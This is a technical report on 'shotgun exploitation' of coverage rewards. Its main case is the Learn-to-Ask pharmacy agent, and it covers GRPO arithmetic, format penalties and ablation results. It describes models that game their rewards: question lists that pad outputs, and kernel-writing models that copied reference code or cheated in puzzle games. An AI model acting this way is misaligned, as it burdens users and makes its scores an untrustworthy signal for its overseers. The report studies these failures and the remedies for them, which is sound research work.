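# Shotgun exploitation of coverage rewards in language-model agents, and the format penalties used against it

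## What the exploit is, and the ideas needed to follow it

In shotgun exploitation, a language model writes many candidate answers instead of choosing one, which makes it more likely that at least one is valid. A model can learn this behaviour in training whenever a task has several acceptable answers and the reward depends only on whether the output contains one of them.

A pharmacy assistant program might be trained to question customers before it recommends a medicine. A customer writes in with a cough but doesn't mention whether they have a fever, whether the cough brings up phlegm, or how long it has lasted. During training, a second program, the grader, gives each of the assistant's messages 1 point if it asks about any of these three facts and 0 otherwise. "Do you have a fever?" earns the point, and so does a message that asks about fever, phlegm, duration, allergies, pregnancy, smoking,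 sleep, diet, pets and recent travel. The long message can never score below the short one because the rule never deducts points, though most customers would presumably prefer the short one.

The case simplifies an example from *Grounded in Reality*, in which Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Learn-to-Ask, a system that learns from real pharmacists' logs how to question patients. In their example, the customer has a cold and a bad cough, and the missing facts are fever, the type of cough and the colour of the phlegm. They named the behaviour of asking many questions the "shotgun effect". The missing facts make up the *target set*, and matching any item in it counts as a valid hit. An *any-hit reward* gives full credit as soon as one item in the output matches the target set.

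### Why the reward uses a set at all

An alternative is to train the assistant to copy a pharmacist, using supervised fine-tuning. Developers cut off a logged conversation at some point and adjust the model until it produces the question the pharmacist asked next. The weakness of this method here is that good pharmacists ask questions in different orders.

Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a 35-year-old man who has had a cold for two days. One conversation asks whether he has a fever, then what his temperature is, then whether he coughs. Another asks about the cough first, then the fever and temperature. Both end with the same facts. A model trained to copy the first conversation learns to ask about fever first, and its training treats opening with the cough as an error, even though it is a valid way to start.

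Preference training, in which the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one, has a related problem. For the same opening message, the first log yields a pair with the fever question as the better reply and the cough question as the worse one, and the second log yields the same pair with the order reversed.

Using a target set removes the conflict. After the man's first message, the set contains everything the pharmacist went on to find out, and a question about any of it earns the reward, whether the pharmacist asked it first or last. Any remedy for the shotgun effect that again required one exact question would bring the conflict back.

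The set is still crude. Wei and colleagues treat the temperature question as a follow-up for patients who say yes to fever, but the set lists the two facts side by side, and the reward for asking about either is the same. The set also contains only what one pharmacist happened to collect. An agent can ask in a different order without losing reward, but under a plain any-hit reward it earns nothing for a sensible question that this pharmacist never asked.

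### How training turns a score into behaviour

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking one token after another. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents as systems in which a language model receives input from its environment in ordinary language and acts on its own to accomplish a task. The pharmacy assistant's environment is the customer, and its actions are the messages it sends.

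Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs instead of showing it correct answers. Each output receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the model as a learnable "policy", a rule for choosing what to do next, within a chain of decisions. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe each decision as the choice of one token given all the text so far, and the reward as usually zero until the output is complete, when the whole output receives a single number.

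A single number for a whole output is hard to learn from unless there is something to compare it with. Is 0.6 good? An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* or GRPO, which Wei and colleagues also use. It works like this:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Wei and colleagues used 5.
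2. The grader scores each of them.
3. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each output: its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. An update makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those of outputs with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

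Suppose the assistant writes five messages to the customer with the cough (the numbers are invented for illustration). The first asks about fever, the second asks about phlegm, and the third is the ten-question list. The last two ask only about things outside the target set. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. The first three messages each get an advantage of about +0.82, and the last two each get about −1.22.

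So training reinforces the ten-question list exactly as much as the single question about fever. Because GRPO in its basic form gives every token in an output the same advantage, the questions about pets and travel become more probable along with the one about fever, although they contributed nothing to the score.

GRPO also gets no learning signal from the reward when every output in a group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *RePO* (2025) counts this among the method's limitations. Under an any-hit reward, once all five messages are long lists that hit the target set, the reward gives the model no reason to shorten them, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy still works against the long lists.

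### Reward hacking

This kind of exploit is generally called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) defines it as exploiting flaws, ambiguities or unintended shortcuts in a reward function to get high reward without meeting the designer's goal. Yang and colleagues retell a classic case from a boat-racing game that rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The trained agent circled in one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

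The definition of "hacking" doesn't require intent, although the word suggests it. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including lists of questions if they score well. A model could learn to produce these lists without representing anything about graders or rewards.

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking formally by comparing the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. The proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. An any-hit reward fails this test if customers are worse off with ten questions at once than with a single good one, because switching from single questions that sometimes miss to lists that almost never miss would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Whether customers are worse off is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by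 setting, since many clinics give new patients forms with far more than ten questions.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such gaps arise because a reward compresses a complicated aim into one number, so quite different behaviours end up with the same score. In their example, a flawed checker gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Similarly, an any-hit reward can give one well-aimed question the same score as a list of ten.

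The two examples call for different remedies because only the fabricated proof involves a grading error, which a better checker would catch. The pharmacy grader is correct that the long message includes a question about fever, so a more accurate grader would give the same result unless the rule changed.

### Coverage, recall and precision

A *coverage reward* is any reward that rises with the number of targets hit and never falls when the output gains an item. The simplest is the any-hit reward, which rises at the first hit and then stays flat. Another would give one point for each missing fact the agent asks about.

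Here "coverage" always refers to items in a target set. In software testing, code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. The two are similar in that adding a test doesn't lower code coverage either.

People who build search engines met the same weakness long ago and have terms for it. *Recall* is the share of the targets that the output hits, and *precision* is the share of the output's items that are valid. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) points out that a search engine can always reach a recall of 1 by returning every document it has, and that recall never falls as the number of returned documents grows. Recall is therefore a coverage reward, but precision isn't, because each invalid item lowers it.

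The *F-score* combines the two in one number, as a weighted harmonic mean. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula is

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

where β sets the weight of recall. At β = 1 the two weigh the same, and the formula becomes F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, which is the reason for using it. The textbook chapter imagines a collection in which one document in 10,000 is relevant. A system that returned all of them would score 50% on an ordinary average of precision and recall, and 0.02% on F1.

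Here is how three messages fare with the customer who has a cough (again this report's own arithmetic, with fever, phlegm and duration as the target set):

| Message | Any-hit reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, about fever | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three questions, one per missing fact | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The list of ten | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

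The any-hit reward gives all three messages the same score. F1 scores the message with three questions highest, and puts the single question only slightly above the list of ten. Raising β to 2, which favours recall, reverses the order of those two, with the list scoring 0.68 and the single question 0.38.

The right value of β depends on who is searching. In the textbook chapter's example, web users want every result on the first page to be relevant, while paralegals and intelligence analysts tolerate many irrelevant documents so that they miss as few relevant ones as possible.

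### Format terms and stop tokens

A reward can also depend on the form of an output, and the part that does is called the *format term*. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model on mathematics and code with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for format. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between two designated tags, regardless of the reasoning's quality. For an agent that asks questions, the format term can depend on how many questions a message contains. Wei and colleagues use theirs, written Ω, in this way.

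Terms of this kind are easy to add, but they have drawbacks. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language, and found that this slightly lowered performance. The company kept the term because people found the result easier to read. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that every extra component in a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

The *stop token* is a fixed string that the agent outputs to end its questioning once it has enough information to recommend a medicine. It is different from the end-of-sequence token, which every language model produces when it finishes a piece of text. The pharmacy assistant ends each message with an end-of-sequence token and waits for the customer to reply, but it should output the stop token only once in a conversation. Because the stop token is a fixed string, a plain text comparison can show whether the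 agent has stopped and whether it included another question with the token.

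## Why emitting more candidates pays

By definition, a coverage reward never falls when an output gains an item. If the pharmacy assistant starts with any message and adds every other question it could ask, one at a time, the score never drops. A message with every possible question therefore scores at least as high as any other message.

Asking more questions never lowers the any-hit reward or pure recall, because a new question can add a hit but can't undo one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model being trained to write critiques produced far too many because it was rewarded for recall.

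Wei and colleagues instructed their grader to give the full content score if the message's "question(s)" ask directly about any item in the target set. They relied on a separate format term to discourage lists.

"Among the best" allows for ties, and a single question about fever ties with a list of ten if fever is in the target set. But the assistant can't see the target set when it writes. If it is unsure whether fever is included, adding any question that might be the only hit raises its expected reward, so the longer list is the better choice.

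### The chance of at least one hit

Let p be the chance that one candidate hits, and suppose that k candidates hit or miss independently of each other. Each misses with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The k-th candidate makes a difference only if it hits and the k − 1 before it all missed, so it adds p(1 − p)^(k−1). This gain shrinks with each candidate but never reaches zero.

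The same formula describes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k separately sampled solutions passes an automatic check. Pass@k is a common measure of language models, and Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that it never falls as k grows.

For p = 0.13, roughly the rate at which Wei and colleagues' untrained model earned the full content score, the formula gives these values (this report's own arithmetic):

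| Candidates | Chance of at least one hit | Gain from the last candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A model that hits about one time in eight when it asks one question can hit half the time when it asks five, even if it learns nothing more about coughs.

### When candidates overlap

Real candidates are rarely independent. In general, a new candidate raises the chance of at least one hit by the probability that it hits *and* all the earlier ones miss. "Are you running a temperature?" adds almost nothing after "Do you have a fever?". But if exactly one fact is missing and each question asks about a different possibility, the probabilities add up, and five questions at 0.13 each hit with probability 0.65. Five such questions can therefore have a combined hit probability anywhere from 0.13 to 0.65, depending on how much they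 overlap.

Differences between patients, like overlap, reduce the gain from extra questions. The 0.13 is an average, and if the model always hit for 13% of patients and never for the rest, extra questions would not raise its chance of a hit. Barakat and colleagues show that for independent tries, the average chance of a hit across prompts can't exceed the formula's value at the average p. For five independent questions, that average is therefore at most 0.50.

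Unlike a model sampled several times, a model writing a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, using a model they had trained to give a single medical diagnosis. When they sampled it three times, 62% of the diagnoses were distinct, but when they asked it for three in one output, 99% were. On programming tasks, the average number of distinct programs out of three fell from 2.09 with separate samples to 1.93 with a single output. Questions to a patient seem closer to diagnoses than to programs, so overlap probably does little to limit what a list of them covers.

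### Weak models have the most to gain

How much a list helps depends on how good the model's single questions already are. This table (again this report's own arithmetic, assuming independence) compares one question with five:

| p | Chance of a hit with five | Ratio to one question | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.13 | 0.50 | 3.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.33 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
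| 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

The gain from asking five questions instead of one is proportionally largest when the model is weakest. The absolute gain peaks at a p of about one third rather than near zero, because a very weak model usually misses even with five questions.

Listing also changes how much the model gains from asking better questions. With one question, raising p by a small amount raises the expected reward by the same amount. With k questions, it raises the expected reward by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. Barakat and colleagues find that pass@k training weights each prompt by this same factor. For five questions, the factor is 2.9 at p = 0.13, but 0.3 at p = 0.5 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9. A model that always lists five questions therefore gains less and less from improving them once it is moderately good. *RSPO* (2025) likewise argues that making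 the model more accurate is redundant with ten attempts at p = 0.5, because all ten fail less than once in a thousand times.

Barakat and colleagues also show that training for pass@k can make a model less likely to succeed on a single try. This training gives extra weight to prompts the model rarely solves, and changes that help with those prompts can hurt its performance on others.

### One group of five

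Suppose the assistant writes five messages to the customer with the cough. The missing facts are fever, phlegm and duration. Four messages ask one question each, about allergies, pregnancy, smoking and sleep. The fifth asks about allergies, sleep, diet, travel and phlegm. Only the fifth asks about a missing fact, phlegm, so it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. GRPO gives the list an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each single question (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The update makes every token of the list more probable. The question about allergies gets −0.5 when the assistant asks it alone and +2 when it appears in the list, although it was equally useless both times. *RSPO* calls a related problem in training on the best of k responses "hitchhiking".

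The list gets such a large advantage because it is the only success in its group. *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that if a share s of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of about √((1 − s)/s) and each failure about −√(s/(1 − s)). A single success in a group of five gets +2, but if three of the five succeed, each gets only +0.82.

With p = 0.13 and independent questions, the list is the only success in 29% of groups like this one, while any particular single question is the only success in 4%. Averaged over all outcomes, the list's advantage is about +0.70 and each single question's is about −0.17 (this report's own calculation). Training will sometimes push the list down when it misses, but over many groups it favours the list.

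The list also makes it more likely that the model learns from a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability that all G outputs in a group earn the same reward, and so have zero advantage, as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For five single questions at p = 0.13, this probability is about 0.50. Replacing one of them with the list lowers it to about 0.29.

Shotgun exploitation can't start until the model happens to write a list. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this condition in small models trained from scratch on text puzzles, where a model had to learn to switch tools after the usual one failed. Its chance of learning this depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and succeeded. The chance was about 50% with 35 such groups and about 90% with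 80. When switching was too rare at the start, training made it even rarer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used tiny models, so the thresholds may not carry over to a pharmacy assistant. If they did, and one output in a hundred were a five-question list, about 1,400 groups would be enough for even odds (this report's estimate). They also found that the habit, once learned, spread to puzzles where the model had never tried it. Listing might spread from one kind of complaint to another too.

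### Tasks beyond the model's ability

Other kinds of reward hacking are also linked to weaker models. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and rewarded them for correctness and speed. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference program it was meant to replace, or wrote code that fell back on that program.

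They argue that when a model can't write a correct kernel, hacked kernels are probably the only ones that earn a positive reward, and they get "disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization". When training on single attempts, they sampled 16 responses per task. Under Pang and colleagues' rule, a lone success among 16 responses gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each success gets +1 if half the responses succeed.

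Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which still found some hacks, and added stricter checks. They didn't change the normalization to test this explanation. More direct evidence comes from experiments in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which trained models on one mathematics problem at a time. Training on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial tries had erratic effects, and many of these problems made it worse at others. The rewarded outputs for the harmful problems were often shortcuts, such as a correct final answer to a geometry problem with no reasoning.

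Harder tasks can lead models to hack more often, even without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, and most models cheated more often as the games got harder.

These hacks aren't lists, and some depend on flaws that a better checker would catch. As with the shotgun effect, though, a weak model has few honest successes to compete with the exploit. A stronger starting model should therefore reduce the pressure towards lists, but not reverse it, because an extra question still carries no penalty under an any-hit reward.

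### The costs the reward leaves out

Extra questions burden the customer, who has to read and answer them. Wei and colleagues mention user fatigue, but only in connection with ending the conversation at the right time. That limits the number of messages, not their length.

Another drawback is that some questions go unanswered. Wei and colleagues train on stored conversations, so no customer replies to the messages the model writes in training. The grader sees the dialogue so far and the target set, and is instructed to score only the last message. Suppose a real customer would answer the first two of five questions and ignore the rest. At p = 0.13, the model would have a 0.24 chance of learning a missing fact but a 0.50 chance of collecting the any-hit reward.

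Grading each message alone also ignores what could happen in later turns. An assistant that asks about fever and is told "no" can skip the question about temperature, while a list has to include both from the start. Five single questions over five turns have at least as good a chance of a hit as five at once, since the assistant can use each answer to choose the next question, but the any-hit reward still gives the first miss a zero.

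Lists can also save time, since a customer in a hurry might prefer five questions at once to five rounds of messages. The reward measures neither this benefit nor the drawbacks. If it subtracted even a small fixed amount per question, the best list would have a finite length, because the gain from each further question shrinks towards zero.

### When a long list is the goal

Some questions have many correct answers, so an agent that stops after finding one gives an incomplete response. *SPADER* (Shi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents on such questions, for example which launch sites around the world had successful orbital launches in 2021. Its reward gives credit for each valid answer the agent newly finds, with a bonus for answers that few parallel attempts found, but it also penalizes every search and scores the final list by F1. On one benchmark, a model trained this way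 had a recall of 0.31, against 0.18 for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. Its precision was also higher, at 0.47 against 0.42, so the higher recall didn't come from padding the list.

Lists also make sense when something other than the user sorts through them, though the pharmacy's customer has nothing to do that. A programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function and let automatic tests reject the faulty ones, so wrong candidates waste only computing time. Pass@k was designed for this setting.

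Puri and colleagues instead want lists because a doctor who doesn't yet have all the facts should consider several diagnoses. They ask the model for a fixed number of distinct answers, three in the medical task, and reward it for each correct one. When only one answer is correct, this is an any-hit reward, but the prompt sets the list's length, so the model can't raise its score by writing a longer one. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) enforces a similar limit when it scores the output, ignoring any answers beyond the number the prompt requested.

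## Learn-to-Ask: a questioning agent rewarded for any missing fact it asks about

Learn-to-Ask turns logged pharmacy conversations into training examples for an agent that has to decide what to ask a customer and when to stop. Wei and colleagues at Alibaba used the rest of each conversation as a record of what the pharmacist still needed to find out. They chose not to train the agent on simulated customers because realistic answers to any medical question are hard to simulate, and an agent can learn to exploit the flaws of a crude simulation.

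### From conversations to training examples

The data come from Alibaba's *RealMedConv*, a public set of 2,000 conversations between licensed pharmacists and people seeking over-the-counter medicine. The conversations cover 20 common, mild conditions and typically last three to five turns. Alibaba machine-translated them from Chinese and withheld the names of the medicines, leaving a marker where the pharmacist would have looked one up. Wei and colleagues used 1,600 for training and 400 for evaluation.

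They process each conversation in four steps:

1. They cut it at every turn. The part before the cut is what the agent will see, and the part after it stays hidden from the agent.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads both parts and lists the medically important facts that the customer reveals only after the cut. This list is the target set, written I*.
3. A rule sets the correct decision. It is "continue" if the target set contains anything, and "stop" if the set is empty or the conversation has reached its end.
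4. During training, the agent reads the part before the cut and writes its next message, which a grader scores against the target set and the correct decision.

In their example of the customer with a cold and a bad cough, the pharmacist asks about fever, and the customer has none. The pharmacist then asks whether the cough brings up phlegm, and the customer replies that it does and that the phlegm is yellow. This conversation yields three training examples:

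| Where the cut falls | Target set | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| After the customer's first message | Fever, type of cough, colour of phlegm | Continue |
| After the answer about fever | Type of cough, colour of phlegm | Continue |
| After the answer about phlegm | Empty | Stop |

The target set includes the colour of the phlegm, even though the customer volunteered it and the pharmacist never asked. An agent that asks about it gets full credit.

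Training took 385 steps of 64 examples each and went through the data four times. The dataset therefore had about 6,200 examples, or nearly four per conversation (this report's calculation).

The method assumes that the pharmacists asked the right questions and stopped at the right time. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the agent inherits the pharmacists' habits, including their preference for short conversations.

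### The information graph

Learn-to-Ask justifies the target set with an "information graph". Its nodes are facts that could matter for the recommendation, and arrows lead from each fact to its natural follow-ups. For the 35-year-old man with a cold, arrows lead from his first message to fever and to cough, and another leads from fever to temperature. A conversation is a path through the graph, and a good one visits enough nodes to support a recommendation, which many different paths can do.

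Imitation and preference training teach the model individual steps from one question to the next, while the target set lists all the facts the pharmacist had yet to ask about.

Learn-to-Ask never builds the graph, so the arrows don't affect the reward. The graph is an argument for using a set, and the experiments have to show whether it matters in practice.

### The reward

The *content score*, written R_a, is 1 if the agent's message asks directly about something in the target set, 0.5 if the message is relevant but doesn't hit, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Wei and colleagues included the middle value because a model that seldom hits would otherwise learn very little from its attempts. The *decision score*, R_s, is 1 if the agent continues or stops correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The whole reward is

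R = R_s(1 + βR_a) + Ω

where β sets the weight of the content score and Ω is the format term.

Multiplying by R_s means the agent gets credit for a good question only if asking was the right decision. Giving one part of a reward only when another part has been earned is called *gating*. The 1 inside the brackets means a correct decision still earns some reward when the question is useless.

The format term, Ω, is also gated, so it is 0 if the agent's decision to continue or stop is wrong. If the agent rightly continues, Ω is 1 for exactly one question, 0.5 for exactly two, and 0 for three or more. If it rightly stops, Ω is 1 when the output is only the stop token, and 0 otherwise.

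Wei and colleagues do not specify a value for β in the formula. AgentScope, an open-source toolkit for building agents, includes sample code for the method that sets β to 2 and gives every correct stop a content score of 1. These choices fit the published results, since using them to combine the average decision, content and format scores reproduces the smaller model's reported total reward to within 0.001, both before and after training (this report's own check).

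For the customer with the cough, at a point where fever is still in the target set, the rewards with β = 2 are:

| The agent's output | R_s | R_a | Ω | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question, about fever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two questions, one of them about fever | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A list of ten questions, including fever | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One relevant question that doesn't hit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
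| One irrelevant question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The stop token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wei and colleagues describe Ω as a penalty, but it works as a bonus that longer messages don't receive. They explain in an appendix that they require exactly one question "to avoid the 'shotgun effect'". The list of ten questions still gets the same reward as a single relevant question that doesn't ask about a missing fact, so whether lists are the better strategy depends on how often single questions do ask about one.

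### One grader for form and content

The language model that extracts the target sets is also the grader. It writes out its reasoning, then gives the format and content scores in a single pass.

AgentScope published an example of the grader's output. A patient reports a fever of 38.5°C, nausea, a blocked nose, an itchy throat and a cough, and has taken paracetamol twice. The target set contains only a sharp, needle-like ear pain that had occurred twice. Three sampled messages ask about body aches, about reactions to paracetamol and about allergies. The grader gave each 1 for format and 0.5 for content.

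With β = 2, all three messages earn a reward of 3. If they formed a whole GRPO group, every advantage would be zero and their rewards would provide no training signal. Little in the complaint points to the ear, so a single question would ask about it only by luck, but a list of questions covering the whole body would have included it.

Wei and colleagues calibrate the extractor and grader prompts against small sets of human-checked examples. They choose the grader's prompt to keep its scores close to human scores. They evaluate the extractor's prompt by F1, so adding unneeded facts to the target set lowers its score by reducing precision. The agent's own questions aren't tested for precision, because the content score ignores it and Ω only counts the questions.

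### A single question that suits almost everyone

An agent can hit the target set without paying attention to the patient by asking many questions, or by asking one question that nearly every pharmacist asks sooner or later, such as whether the customer is pregnant. Wei and colleagues warn that if such facts stay in the target sets, the model may learn to ask about them in almost any context. The format term can't discourage this because the message contains only one question.

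Their remedy is to remove generic facts from the target sets. They suggest counting how often each fact appears in a few hundred examples and treating it as generic if it appears in more than, say, 80% of them. Alternatively, a person could read the examples and would soon notice that allergies, current medicines, past illnesses and pregnancy keep coming up.

A threshold of 80% seems high. A fact that appears in 60% of the target sets would survive the filter, and an agent that always asked about it would hit 60% of the time, which is higher than the best hit rate Wei and colleagues report for any trained model, 49%. Even a question about a fact the filter removed can earn partial credit, as the question about allergies did in AgentScope's example. However, ModelScope's *Learning to Ask*, a later tutorial based on the method, lowers the content score for generic questions to 0.1.

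The filter may also change the correct decision. If pregnancy is the only thing the pharmacist has left to ask about, removing it empties the target set, and under the decision rule the agent should stop. The agent would then earn nothing for asking a question that matters for safety. Wei and colleagues mention examples with an empty target set and the label "continue", so they may have handled some of these cases differently. They also propose, as future work, a penalty for conversations that end without a critical safety question, such as one about allergies. A fixed checklist might be simpler than a reward for questions that every customer should be asked.

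### Results on the stored conversations

Wei and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They report a good-hit rate, which is the share of messages with a content score of 1 on turns where the agent rightly continued. Stopping accuracy is the share of turns calling for a stop on which the agent stopped. The format score is the average of Ω over all turns. Each cell gives the 7B model first and the 32B model second:

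| Version | Good-hit rate | Stopping accuracy | Format score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.74 / 0.87 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| Preference training | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.36 / 0.87 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Without the content score | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
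| Without the decision score | 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| Scores added, not multiplied | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.90 |

Learn-to-Ask roughly tripled the good-hit rate of both models, and the 7B model went from almost never stopping to stopping correctly 93% of the time. Wei and colleagues suspect that the larger model did slightly worse because it had too little data. CISPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates differently, raised the good-hit rates further, to 0.47 and 0.49.

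The format score also depends on whether the model stops asking at the right time, because Ω is 0 after any wrong decision, even if the question is perfectly formed. The untrained 7B model made the right decision on 75% of turns, so its format score could not have exceeded 0.75. After training, the limit was 0.94. Part of the format score's rise from 0.63 to 0.92 therefore comes from better decisions about when to stop.

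A model could inflate its good-hit rate by writing lists of questions, but the high format score after training helps rule this out. The reported accuracies imply that about 73% of the evaluation turns called for another question. So when the trained 7B model rightly continued, at most about 7% of its messages contained anything other than exactly one question (this report's own calculation), which is too few for lists to explain the rise in the good-hit rate from 0.13 to 0.41. The rise could come from better-aimed questions or from single questions that happen to suit many patients, and the good-hit rate doesn't distinguish between them.

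AgentScope repeated the training with the 7B model and got smaller gains. The good-hit rate rose from 0.12 to 0.25 when the model replied directly, and to 0.22 when it ran inside an agent framework. Stopping accuracy rose from 0.02 to above 0.9 in both cases. When the model replied directly, its format score was only 0.71, although it made the right decision on 92% of turns. Either many of its messages had the wrong number of questions or it often added text to the stop token, but the averages don't show which.

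### How fair the baselines are

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the good-hit rate of both models, which fits the argument that copying one path generalizes badly. But the drop could also have other causes, such as the pharmacists' messages in the logs that aren't questions. The conversation in AgentScope's example opens with a request to wait because many people are asking for advice. A model that learns to copy such messages will score badly whatever order it asks its questions in.

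The preference-training baseline doesn't test the argument about conflicting logs, because each training pair matched the pharmacist's next message with an irrelevant one written by a language model. No pair compared a question about fever with one about a cough, so the conflict that the information graph is supposed to reveal couldn't arise. The 32B model correctly continued on only 52% of turns, a collapse that Wei and colleagues blame instead on a preference signal too simple to teach both what to ask and when to stop.

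Both baselines also used a shorter prompt that didn't require exactly one question. This may explain some of their low format scores, and it makes those scores a poor measure of the training methods' effects.

### The live service

Wei and colleagues also deployed a 32B model in a medication assistant with thousands of users a day. They trained it on over 100 times as much data, covering ten times as many conditions, and found that at this scale the 32B model clearly outperformed the 7B one. For four weeks, they sent some users to the new model and others to its predecessor.

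The new model had an information completeness rate of 93% and a good-question rate of 88%. Wei and colleagues treat these as the live counterparts of stopping accuracy and the average content score, but they give no figures for the predecessor. They also found that conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a human-staffed service. That comparison isn't part of the four-week test, and the two services may have attracted different customers. A purchase also doesn't show that the customer bought the right medicine.

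Wei and colleagues report, in the abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that the agent surpassed an internal expert baseline in a professional audit. The audit is better evidence of quality than sales are, but neither isolates the effect of the format term, because the deployed agent differs from its predecessor and from human pharmacists in many other ways.

### What the ablations leave out

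Wei and colleagues ran ablations, removing one score at a time, and the results indicate that each score trains the skill it measures. Without the content score, the good-hit rate was only 0.19 for both models. When they removed the decision score, they trained only on turns that called for another question, and the 7B model almost never stopped asking.

The test of gating is less informative. Wei and colleagues replaced the product with a sum, R_s + βR_a + Ω, and concluded that multiplying has a slight but consistent advantage. The 7B model had a higher good-hit rate with the product, but the 32B model did at least as well with the sum on every reported measure.

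Gating probably makes little difference, because the content score is already nearly always zero in the cases where gating would withhold it. If the agent asks a question when it should have stopped, the target set is empty, so the question can't match anything. If it stops when it should have continued, there is usually no question to score. An earlier version of AgentScope's code set the content score to zero after every wrong decision in both variants, so they differed only in the weight of the content score.

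None of the ablations removes Ω. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wei and colleagues keep it in the reward in every run, and all three training modes in AgentScope's code include the format score. The main prompt also tells the agent to ask exactly one question, in a single sentence with two or three answer choices. When Wei and colleagues had a language model search for a better prompt, the best one it found contained the same rule. They therefore assert the shotgun effect without measuring it, because no run tests the agent with the content score as the only influence on the number of questions.

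The run without the content score comes closest to separating the effect of Ω from that of the prompt. According to the paper's appendix, this run used the shorter prompt, which omits the one-question rule, and both models still reached a format score of 0.92, so Ω may be enough to keep messages to one question. But AgentScope's code uses the full prompt in this mode, and without credit for hits, writing lists of questions would not raise a model's reward anyway.

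The untrained 7B model provides some indirect support for the prediction. It was prompted to ask exactly one question, but by this report's own calculation from its format score, 11% to 34% of its messages on turns where it rightly continued broke this rule. Some of these messages may have contained no question at all. If they were all lists of questions, spread evenly over the examples, about 45% to 88% of the groups of five would have contained at least one list from the start. Training would then have had lists to reinforce, which is the condition that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied.

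## Trained models that flooded the grader

Unlike Wei and colleagues, several groups first trained models without a format term that limits the number of items. When the models flooded the grader with items, these groups changed the reward.

### A chemistry agent that kept calling tools

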